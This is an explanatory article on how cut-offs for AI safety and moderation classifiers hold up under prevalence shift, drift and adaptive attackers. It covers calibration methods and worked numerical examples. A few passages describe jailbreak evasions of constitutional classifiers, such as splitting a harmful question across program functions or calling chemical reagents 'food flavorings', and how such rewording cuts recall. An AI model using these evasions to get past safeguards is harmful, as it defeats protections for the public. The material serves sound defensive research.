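# Threshold Stability in Safety Classifiers under Changing Traffic and Adaptive Attackers

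## What a cut-off on a safety classifier promises

A safety classifier is a program that scores each message, file or person, giving higher scores to those more likely to be harmful. Its operator picks a cut-off, and the system acts on any item that scores above it by blocking the item, sending it to a human reviewer or restricting the user. Operators usually defend the cut-off by citing an error rate, such as blocking one harmless message in a thousand or missing one attack in ten. That rate comes from a measurement on a particular sample at a particular time. Threshold stability is the extent to which the rate still holds after the traffic changes, the developer retrains the classifier, or attackers learn what gets through.

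Much of the recent work concerns chatbots. Developers put classifiers around a language model to detect misuse and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the model's own training to refuse. The classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models check every user request, and the files and search results the model reads, for topics such as offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. When the biology classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). OpenAI also flags some users as potentially high risk and can make its GPT-6 Astra model refuse their requests more readily, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

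Content moderation applies the same kind of classifier to posts, comments and pictures. OpenAI's free moderation model, described in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* advises developers to use the flag as a first decision and the scores for logging, routing and human-review queues.

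Systems that look for known child abuse images compute a compact fingerprint of each uploaded picture and compare it with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already confirmed. The closeness of the match serves as the score, and someone still has to choose the cut-off. A new image has no fingerprint on the list, so finding it requires a trained classifier. OpenAI offers one to approved organisations and tells developers not to send suspected material to its general moderation model.

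### From score to decision

The simplest system flags an item x when its score s(x) exceeds a cut-off τ (tau). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state while it processes a prompt. They also tried a version with two cut-offs, in which prompts scoring below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and a larger language model judges those in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to the larger model gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the larger model alone, though the error bars were wide.

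A classifier that scores a reply while the model is writing it applies the cut-off many times. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that produces a new score at every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the reply at the first score above the cut-off. The highest score in the reply therefore determines whether it is stopped, and a long reply has more chances to exceed the cut-off than a short one.

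A cut-off applies only to the classifier it was chosen for. Perspective API, a service that scores online comments, will close after 31 December 2026 and will offer no direct help to users moving to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A publisher that uses a cut-off of 0.7 with Perspective API cannot assume the same cut-off will work with another classifier, because it may pick out quite different comments.

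### Four outcomes, and a worked example

In this hypothetical example, a service handles one million items a day, and the prevalence, or share of items that are harmful, is 1 in 1,000. The scores of harmless items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of harmful items follow one with mean 4.37 and the same standard deviation. The operator sets the cut-off at 3.09, so 0.1% of harmless items score above it. The harmful mean is 1.28 standard deviations above the cut-off, so 90% of harmful items score above it too. A day's traffic then divides as follows.

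| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 998,001 (true negatives) | 998,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the system flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 999 of 999,000, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 900 of 1,899, or about 47%. It depends on the prevalence as well as on the other two rates. People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which in this example is more than half.

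Recall and the false-positive rate together make up the operating point of a cut-off on a given population. Moving the cut-off trades one against the other:

| Cut-off | False-positive rate | Recall | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 99.1% | about 22,700 | 9 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 90% | 999 | 100 |
| 4.37 | 0.0006% | 50% | 6 | 500 |

Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

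The example and every row of the table above have an AUROC of 0.999, because AUROC measures the whole ranking and does not depend on a cut-off. It averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, most of which no operator would tolerate. Rates from 0 to 0.1% make up only one thousandth of that range, so a classifier that caught nothing at those rates and everything above them would also have an AUROC of 0.999. Its recall would be zero where the example's is 90%.

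Real detectors come close to this. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) documents model updates that shift the false-positive rate while AUROC hardly changes. Tehabsim and colleagues also compared their measurements with two normal curves of equal spread, which the worked example assumes. For several attack families, the curves implied a much higher detection rate than the detector achieved. The example is therefore useful for showing the arithmetic, but it probably overstates how well any real system would perform.

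### Four things the number can mean

An operator may justify a cut-off by a probability, a false-positive budget, a precision target or a recall target. Each depends on a different part of the population.

If a classifier's scores are probabilities of harm, eight in ten items that score 0.8 are harmful, and every item flagged by a cut-off at 0.5 is more likely harmful than not. The probability of harm at a given score depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items with that score. In the worked example, the harmful curve at 3.09 is about 52 times as high as the harmless one, but there are 999 harmless items for every harmful one, so an item that scores exactly 3.09 has only a 5% chance of being harmful. The chance reaches 50% at a score of about 3.77. Many classifiers output scores between 0 and 1 that are not probabilities. A forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, quotes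 OpenAI's documentation as saying that its category scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

With a false-positive budget, the operator fixes the share of harmless items that the system may flag and accepts whatever recall results. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose cut-offs that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. WildChat was their calibration set, the sample used to choose the cut-off, and 0.1% was the nominal rate. The realised rate is the rate the cut-off produces in use. Two of their systems with this setting refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Those figures include correct refusals as well as false positives, so both systems stayed well within the budget.

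A false-alarm budget should be stated with the harmless population it applies to. Sharma and colleagues used three budgets: at most 0.5% added false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations, at most 5% false positives on single-turn ones, and at most 5% added false positives on OR-Bench, a set of difficult harmless prompts. They kept the cut-offs that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that harmless examples alone can certify that a cut-off meets a false-alarm budget, but they leave its recall unknown.

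Precision matters most to the people who review flagged items. At five minutes a case, the 999 harmless items in the worked example would take reviewers 83 hours every day. A precision target depends on both score distributions and on the prevalence, so it is the most vulnerable to change of the three error-rate promises.

A recall target sets the share of harmful items that the system must flag, and it depends only on harmful items. Cunningham and colleagues used one for the low-compute first stage of a two-stage system. They set the cut-off low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal red-teaming, in which people attack the system on the developer's behalf. As a result, about 10% of all traffic went on to the second stage. This was acceptable because a first-stage flag triggered another check rather than a refusal. Their target covers the attacks that the red team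 had thought of, so meeting it does not guarantee the same recall on the attacks that will arrive.

An operator can set a single cut-off to meet only one of these targets. Once the operator has fixed the false-positive rate, the data determine recall and precision. Sharma and colleagues favoured robustness in the design and cut-offs of an early prototype, and it refused about 44% of traffic on the Claude.ai site. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but this required new training data and a longer list of permitted content as well as new cut-offs, and the later version guarded against a narrower set of harms.

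Some operators aim at none of the four directly. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Their cut-off minimises that sum on their validation data, and an operator with other weights would want a different one. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of very probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin". When it launched Fable 5, the blocked region included almost all biology queries. It then rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. For hacking, Anthropic chose a wider margin on Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable. Such a margin favours recall but does not commit the operator to a specific level of it.

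### Four ways the population can change

Label shift is a change in prevalence while the score distributions of harmful and harmless items each stay the same. Suppose that the operator in the worked example bans a ring of accounts that sent half of the harmful items, and that those items resembled the other harmful ones. The system now catches 450 of 500 harmful items and still flags about 1,000 harmless ones. Recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged, but precision has dropped from 47% to 31%.

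Under covariate shift, the items look different but the correct label for any given item stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on short prompts and then tested it on very long ones, including attacks that placed a harmful request before, after or among large amounts of code. It missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. It raised no false alarms on harmless long prompts, so checking only the false-positive rate would not have revealed the problem. Another of their designs, which relies on the highest-scoring tokens in a prompt, caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones. An operator who knows only that inputs have become longer therefore can't predict which error rate will rise.

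Concept drift changes which items count as harmful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newer safeguards for hacking produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. If Anthropic had changed this rule without updating the classifier, a flag on a request to find vulnerabilities would have been correct before the change and a false positive after it, even if the wording of the request was identical.

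An adaptive attacker changes the harmful items in response to the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it, and others who got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Suppose such rewording lowers the mean harmful score in the worked example from 4.37 to 3.09. Recall then falls from 90% to 50%, and the number of harmful items that get through each day rises from 100 to 500. The number of harmless items flagged each day stays at 999.

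The table sets each kind of change against each promise, on the assumption that nothing else changes at the same time.

| | Probability of harm | False-positive budget | Precision target | Recall target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Breaks | Holds | Breaks | Holds |
| Covariate shift | Can break | Can break | Can break | Can break |
| Concept drift | Can break | Can break | Can break | Can break |
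| Adaptive attackers | Can break | Holds | Can break | Can break |

The entry for covariate shift and probability has an exception when the score equals the true probability of harm for every item. Such a score would stay correct if the mix of items changed. But a score reduces a long prompt to one number, and two prompts with the same score can carry different risks, so a change in the mix can change the probability of harm at a given score.

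The two rows in which the false-positive budget holds also cover fewer cases than they appear to. Strict label shift requires new harmful items to resemble the old ones, but a jailbreak that spreads on a forum will usually bring new kinds of harmful prompts as well as more of them. Under adaptive attack, the budget holds only while harmless users behave as before and the operator keeps the cut-off fixed. Lowering the cut-off to recover the lost recall produces more false positives. In the worked example, returning to 90% recall after the attackers' rewording requires a cut-off of 1.81, which flags about 35,000 harmless items a day.

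## How precision changes with the share of harmful content

An operator can calculate precision from recall r, the false-positive rate f and the prevalence π. The harmful items that the system flags make up a share rπ of all traffic, and the harmless items that it flags make up a share f(1 − π). Bayes' rule then gives:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a form that is easier to work with:

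correct flags per false flag = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

In the worked example, recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, so the system is 900 times as likely to flag a harmful item as a harmless one. But at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, which leaves about 0.9 correct flags for every false one. Each further tenfold fall in prevalence cuts that figure about tenfold. For a million items, the results are:

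| Prevalence | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

To keep both precision and recall at 90% when 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001%, a hundredth of the present rate. Raising the cut-off can't achieve this, because it also lowers recall. The operator would need a better classifier that gave harmful items a mean score of about 5.55 instead of 4.37.

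Published results follow the same arithmetic. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) evaluates detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. One detector's precision was 89% when one input in ten was an injection, 43% at one in a hundred, and 7% at one in a thousand. All three figures fit a ratio of recall to false-positive rate of about 75, so only the prevalence differs between them. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a cut-off chosen to catch 80% of attacks. When attacks made up 2% of the agents' runs, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, its calculated precision was 0.4%.

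### Why a precision target needs a moving cut-off

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that pure label shift leaves recall and the false-positive rate unchanged. A fixed classifier's output depends only on the item it is scoring. If the distribution of harmful items stays the same, the same share of them will score above any given cut-off, however many arrive. The same argument applies to harmless items. Because both rates stay the same at every cut-off, the ROC curve does not change.

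Precision has no such protection, so an operator who promises a fixed precision must move the cut-off whenever prevalence changes. In the worked example, a target of 90% precision requires these settings:

| Prevalence | Cut-off for 90% precision | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.09 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.77 | 0.008% | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.40 | 0.0005% | 49% |

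The operator gives up recall to keep precision constant. This is one reason *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) ties scores to false-positive rates, which depend only on harmless traffic.

Falling precision can even be a sign of success. Suppose the classifier deters nine in ten attackers, so that prevalence drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Harmful items that get through fall from 100 a day to 10. But reviewers now see about 11 false flags for every correct one, up from roughly one, and a manager who follows only precision will conclude that the classifier has got worse. Raising the cut-off to 3.77 would bring precision back to 47%, but 27 harmful items a day would get through instead of 10.

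A classifier with high precision can also miss most harmful content. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined the moderation labels on Bluesky, a social network. The researchers agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. In 1,000 random posts, though, they judged 4.5 times as many posts harmful as the service had labelled, which implies a recall of about 22%. This estimate is rough because a random sample of that size contains few harmful posts, but a sample of only labelled posts, however large, could not have revealed the low recall.

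Whether the operator should raise the cut-off after successful deterrence depends on how bad each kind of error is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that, if correct decisions carry no loss, flagging an item is worthwhile when its probability of harm is at least the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. An operator who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore flag anything with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. In the worked example, that probability corresponds to a score of 3.26 when prevalence is 1 in 1,000 and 3.79 when it is 1 in 10,000. So even this operator should raise the cut-off when harm becomes rarer, and accept that recall falls from 87% to 72%. The calculation leaves out the attackers, who may come back if more of their items get through.

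### Correcting a probability for a new prevalence

Elkan's rule needs a probability of harm that is correct for current traffic, and most classifiers learn their probabilities from a training set with a different prevalence. Both Elkan and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a correction that requires no retraining. Let p be the old probability of harm for an item, π the old prevalence and π′ the new one. The corrected probability p′ is:

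p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

The formula multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of the class's new share to its old share, then rescales the two results to sum to 1.

If an item had an 80% probability of harm when prevalence was 1 in 1,000, its corrected probability is about 29% when prevalence falls to 1 in 10,000. The new share of traffic divided by the old share is 0.1 for harmful items and about 1.001 for harmless items. Multiplying the original probabilities by these ratios gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for harmful and 0.2 × 1.001 ≈ 0.2 for harmless, and 0.08 / 0.28 is about 29%. An operator who flags items at 50% would have flagged this item before the change and should now let it pass.

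The correction can be much larger when the training set contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, as in medical studies that recruit as many patients as healthy people. If a classifier trained on such a set gives an item a 0.9 probability of being harmful, the corrected probability at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 is 0.009.

The correction never changes the order of the items, so it can't help the classifier separate harmful items from harmless ones. Correcting the probabilities and keeping the cut-off at 50% has the same effect as moving the cut-off on the raw scores. In the worked example, each tenfold fall in prevalence raises the equivalent raw cut-off by about 0.53.

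Elkan's theorem applies to true probabilities, so a classifier whose probabilities were wrong before the change will still give wrong ones afterwards. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of an item as independent, tend to rank items well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding the cut-off for these classifiers by experiment.

### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

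The correction also requires the new prevalence, which an operator rarely knows. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of patients for several months and then, one week in January, flags 5%. The hospital has no confirmed diagnoses for that week, but the share of patients flagged is evidence of how many are ill.

The confusion-matrix method uses only that share. If the system flags a share a of all items, then a = rπ + f(1 − π), and solving for prevalence gives:

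π = (a − f) / (r − f)

If the share of flagged items in the worked example falls from 0.190% to 0.109%, subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.1% leaves 0.009%. Dividing that by 0.899 gives a prevalence of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one linear equation per class. Saerens and colleagues already called this the standard method, and Lipton and colleagues later added bounds on its error and applied it to modern image classifiers.

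Their version has three conditions:

- Label shift must hold.
- Every class in the new data must also occur in the old data.
- The classifier's outputs must distinguish the classes, which for two classes means that r and f differ.

The classifier may be biased or uncalibrated, provided that the operator has measured its error rates correctly on labelled data.

That condition is hard to meet when harm is rare. If the true false-positive rate in the example is 0.11% rather than 0.10%, the method will estimate a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 as about 2.1 in 10,000. If the true rate is 0.09%, the estimate will be negative. Lipton and colleagues warn that their method can produce negative weights for rare classes, and they set these to zero before retraining. Even if r and f are known exactly, chance will typically cause estimates from a day's million items to range from about 30 to 170 harmful items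 when the expected number is 100.

Saerens and colleagues proposed expectation-maximisation (EM) instead, which uses the probability the classifier assigns to each item rather than just a count of flags. EM starts from the prevalence in the training set, corrects every item's probability for the current estimate of prevalence, and averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing.

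Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items gives four new items probabilities of being harmful of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Their average, 35%, replaces 50% as the estimated prevalence. Correcting the probabilities for a prevalence of 35% lowers their average to 28%, and another round lowers it to 25%. The estimate settles at about 22%. Real use requires far more than four items, but the steps are the same.

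EM also assumes label shift, and it needs reasonably accurate probabilities and enough new data. It finds the prevalence that makes the new data most likely, though in principle it can stop at a local maximum. Earlier experiments had found maximum-likelihood estimates like this one to be robust, and *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives theoretical support for that finding, provided that no class's distribution is a linear combination of the others.

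Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data, using neural networks trained on classes of equal size. At a true prevalence of 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. At 20%, the estimates were 21.4% and 24.2%. EM was also closer on two of three medical data sets, and the confusion-matrix method on the third. Correcting the probabilities with either estimate improved accuracy when prevalence had changed, in one case from 67% to 76% with EM. When prevalence had not changed, the correction slightly reduced accuracy, so the paper recommends first using a statistical test to check for a change.

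These results favour EM where the classifier gives usable probabilities, but they are weak evidence for safety classifiers. The lowest prevalence in the experiments was 10%. In a system where 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, an error of five percentage points would be fifty times the prevalence. Research on estimating prevalence under shift, known as quantification, also covers some kinds of shift better than others. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025), which applies quantification to moderation, reports that researchers have tested most methods under label shift and paid much less attention to covariate shift and concept drift.

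An operator can avoid some of these assumptions by labelling a random sample of current traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day with a language model as the labeller. The system samples risky and widely seen items more often, then weights the results to correct for this, so the estimate doesn't depend on the cut-off used for enforcement. It measures the share of views that went to violating content, rather than the share of items. In three policy areas, with between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect relative week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%.

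The same formula applies to the labeller's errors. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate would report almost double the real figure. Poor recall distorts the estimate far less, since a labeller that missed half of the violations could lower it by at most half. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives. It corrects the published figure once the labeller's false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. A good correction requires people to check many harmless items, because at low prevalence most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate.

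### The dispute over ROC curves

All the corrections above assume label shift, as does a common argument for ROC curves. Advocates recommended these curves partly because a curve should stay the same as one class becomes rarer or more common, so a developer can measure it once and use it at any prevalence. Webb and Ting (2005) argued in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* that this expectation is unreasonable when a class contains subclasses that grow at different rates, or when an item's class depends causally on its features.

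Webb and Ting illustrated the causal problem with a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and he has no other commitments. Suppose that a classifier predicts a game on every pleasant day, and that the golfer is free on half of all days, whatever the weather. If half of all days are pleasant, he plays on 25% of days, and the classifier wrongly predicts a game on a third of the days he doesn't play. If 80% of days are pleasant, he plays on 40% of days, and the false-positive rate doubles to 67%. The change in the weather raised both the prevalence of golf and the share of pleasant days among the days without it.

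Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted this analysis of the golf example but thought Webb and Ting overstated their case. In many problems, they argued, the class causes the features. An infection causes fever and coughing, so an epidemic increases the number of patients without changing the symptoms, unless the organism mutates. Similarly, a worn heating element in a factory produces more faulty lamps of the same kind. In such cases, the true- and false-positive rates and the ROC curve should stay the same.

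They also conceded an exception that matters more for safety classifiers than either of those examples. In mobile-phone fraud, the fraudster's intentions cause the pattern of calls, which is the favourable causal direction. But there are several kinds of fraudster and several kinds of legitimate customer, such as businesses, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies. If these groups grow unevenly, both error rates can change. The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics and disagree only about how often real problems meet the conditions.

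In moderation, a classifier's error rates often change along with the share of harmful content. Some methods of attack spread faster than others, so a rise in misuse can also change the mix of attacks the classifier has to detect. The mix of harmless content can change too. For example, a rule against insulting a protected group applies only to posts that are insulting and aimed at such a group. When a news event leads more people to write about one group, violating posts become more common, but so do harmless posts that mention the group. If the classifier gives those harmless posts higher scores than other harmless posts, its false-positive rate will rise along with the share of violating posts.

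A change in the mix of harmful content can also make precision misleading, in the opposite direction from deterrence. Suppose the 1,000 harmful items in the worked example are 900 openly abusive posts, of which the system catches 95%, and 100 posts in coded language, of which it catches 45%, so overall recall is 90%. The coded posts then increase tenfold while everything else stays the same.

| | Before | After |
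|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Harmful items flagged | 900 | 1,305 |
| Harmful items missed | 100 | 595 |
| Recall | 90% | 69% |
| Precision | 47% | 57% |

Precision improves while the number of missed items grows almost sixfold. The confusion-matrix method would also understate the increase in harmful items, because it would still use a recall of 90% and estimate about 1,450 instead of 1,900.

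Precision can depend just as much on the mix of harmless items. The hijacked-agent detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. When attacks are rare, replacing ordinary runs with hard negatives would cut the detector's precision to about a third of its previous value, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* concludes that a precision figure means little without a description of the harmless examples used to measure it.

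Lipton and colleagues suggest a check on whether label shift is a good approximation. The operator weights the old labelled data to match the estimated new prevalence, then tests whether the weighted data resemble the new traffic. The check is less helpful when harm is rare. In the example with coded language, the growth in coded posts is only 0.09% of all traffic, which a comparison of all items could easily miss. *DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for updating toxicity classifiers, monitors particular kinds of harm as well as the traffic as a whole, because coded or identity-targeted abuse may increase while the overall distribution of text changes only modestly.

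## Choosing a cut-off from a false-positive budget

Precision changes with prevalence, so many developers fix the false-positive rate instead. They score a calibration set of harmless items that the classifier did not see in training. For a false-positive budget α, they set the cut-off at the (1 − α) quantile of these scores, so that a share α of the items lies above it. Tehabsim and colleagues chose the cut-offs for their jailbreak detectors this way.

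Suppose the operator in the worked example has a budget of 0.1% and a calibration set of 10,000 items. The budget allows ten items to score above the cut-off, so the operator sets it at the eleventh-highest score, which will be close to 3.09 in a typical sample. Only the order of the scores matters, so they need not follow a normal curve or represent probabilities.

The procedure's main advantage is that it needs no harmful examples. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 items contains about 9,990 harmless ones, while collecting 10,000 harmful items would mean searching through ten million. Berlin adds that the number of harmless items is large and well known, whereas precision depends on the number of flagged items, which is small and varies with attacks that nobody can list in advance.

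Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, point out that labelled collections of harmful examples also go out of date, because new jailbreaks and new kinds of harm keep appearing. They therefore built the detector itself from safe data, scoring each prompt by how unusual it looks inside the language model. On Llama 3 8B, their best detector of this kind had an AUROC of 0.937, against 0.972 for a simple classifier that also learned from unsafe examples.

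### How many harmless items the budget needs

A calibration set is a random sample, so the realised rate will differ from the budget. If a cut-off has a true false-positive rate of p, the rate measured on n harmless items will fall within about 2√(p(1 − p)/n) of p in 95% of samples. For small p, the factor 1 − p is close to 1 and drops out. Berlin sets the margin equal to rp, where r is the relative half-width that the operator will accept, and solves for n:

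n = 4 / (r²p)

The operator needs 4 / (0.0625 × 0.001) = 64,000 harmless items to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 25% (between 0.075% and 0.125%). Estimating it to within 10% takes 400,000 items. A target of 0.01% takes ten times as many items for the same relative precision.

Multiplying both sides by p gives np = 4/r², where np is the number of harmless items expected to score above the cut-off. For a half-width of 25%, this number is 64, whatever the target. In the example, only about ten of the 10,000 items would score above the cut-off, which gives a half-width of 63%, so the realised rate could plausibly lie between 0.04% and 0.16%.

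Berlin's formula is approximate but close enough for planning. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated exact sample sizes. He found that 1,806 items are enough to keep the realised rate within one percentage point of a 5% budget with 95% probability, compared with 2,000 under Berlin's formula. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If 64,000 messages come from a few hundred heavy users, they contain less information than 64,000 messages from different people, because each user's messages tend to score alike.

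### Guarantees for a finite sample

Setting the cut-off at the plain quantile often exceeds the budget. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets with about 500 items in each class and set a cut-off on each for a 5% budget. Only about half of the cut-offs kept the actual false-positive rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

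Neyman-Pearson classification limits one error rate and then minimises the other. Tong and colleagues apply it to any classifier that gives scores. They hold out n harmless items and use the k-th lowest score as the cut-off. The realised rate exceeds α only if this score lies below the true (1 − α) quantile, which requires at least k of the n items to fall below that quantile. The chance of this is at most:

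v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The algorithm picks the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than a tolerance δ, such as 5%. The developer can then say that the realised rate is within budget with at least 95% confidence.

Split conformal prediction, a general method for attaching error rates to a model's outputs, gives a different guarantee. "Split" means that the developer keeps the calibration items separate from the training items. If a new harmless item comes from the same source as the n calibration items, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. For a false-positive budget α, the developer sets the cut-off at the calibration score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 10,000 calibration items and a budget of 0.1%, the cut-off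 is the tenth-highest score. A new harmless item exceeds it only if it ranks among the top ten of 10,001, which has a probability of just under 0.1%.

The three rules give these results for 10,000 calibration items, a 0.1% budget and, for Neyman-Pearson, a tolerance of 5%:

| Rule | Cut-off | Average realised rate | Chance of exceeding 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 11th-highest score | 0.11% | 58% |
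| Split conformal | 10th-highest score | 0.10% | 46% |
| Neyman-Pearson | 5th-highest score | 0.05% | 3% |

The extra safety of the Neyman-Pearson rule lowers recall. In the worked example, a false-positive rate of 0.05% corresponds to a cut-off of about 3.29 and a recall of 86% instead of 90%. A larger calibration set reduces this loss, because the cut-off can then allow a false-positive rate closer to the budget.

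The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. As Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, this is of little help to a company that has bought one expensive data set and will use it for every future decision. If the cut-off from that set produces too many false positives, more traffic will not correct it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the realised false-positive rate across calibration sets as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), at least when no scores are tied. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.03 percentage points, almost a third of the budget.

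Shared errors cause more trouble when an operator combines evidence from many items. Bates and colleagues studied Fisher's test, which pools results across a batch to decide whether it contains any outliers. When the nominal false-alarm rate was 5% and the batch was three times the size of the calibration set, the actual rate was 20.5% in the large-sample limit. They also derived a bound on the false-positive rate that holds, with a chosen probability, at every cut-off simultaneously. An operator can so compare several cut-offs and then pick one without invalidating the guarantee, though methods with stronger guarantees of this kind sometimes caught fewer outliers in their experiments.

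Some systems sort items into more than two levels, such as low, medium and high severity. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package, extends the Neyman-Pearson method to ordered categories. It sets the cut-offs in sequence, and each level has its own limit and tolerance for the error of placing an item too low.

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration items together with the future harmless items would not change their joint distribution. Tong and colleagues assume something slightly stronger, that items in each class are independent draws from one distribution, which they name as a limitation. Neither method assumes anything about harmful items or the quality of the classifier. But if harmless users start writing in a new language or asking longer questions, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the classifier and the cut-off stay the same.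 Curated calibration prompts have already proved not to be exchangeable with real traffic. Weighted and online conformal methods are attempts to relax the assumption.

### Harmful items in the calibration set

The guarantees also assume that every calibration item is harmless, but a random sample of traffic may include harmful ones. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that a few unnoticed harmful items usually make the cut-off too strict, so the classifier flags fewer harmless items than the budget allows. This holds if the classifier flags those harmful items at a higher rate than the budget allows for harmless ones. Any useful classifier should meet this condition unless an attacker has planted misleading items.

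The effect can still be large. If the operator in the worked example calibrates on unfiltered traffic, where 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, most of the items above the cut-off are harmful. The cut-off rises to about 3.54, which lowers the false-positive rate to 0.02% and recall from 90% to 80%.

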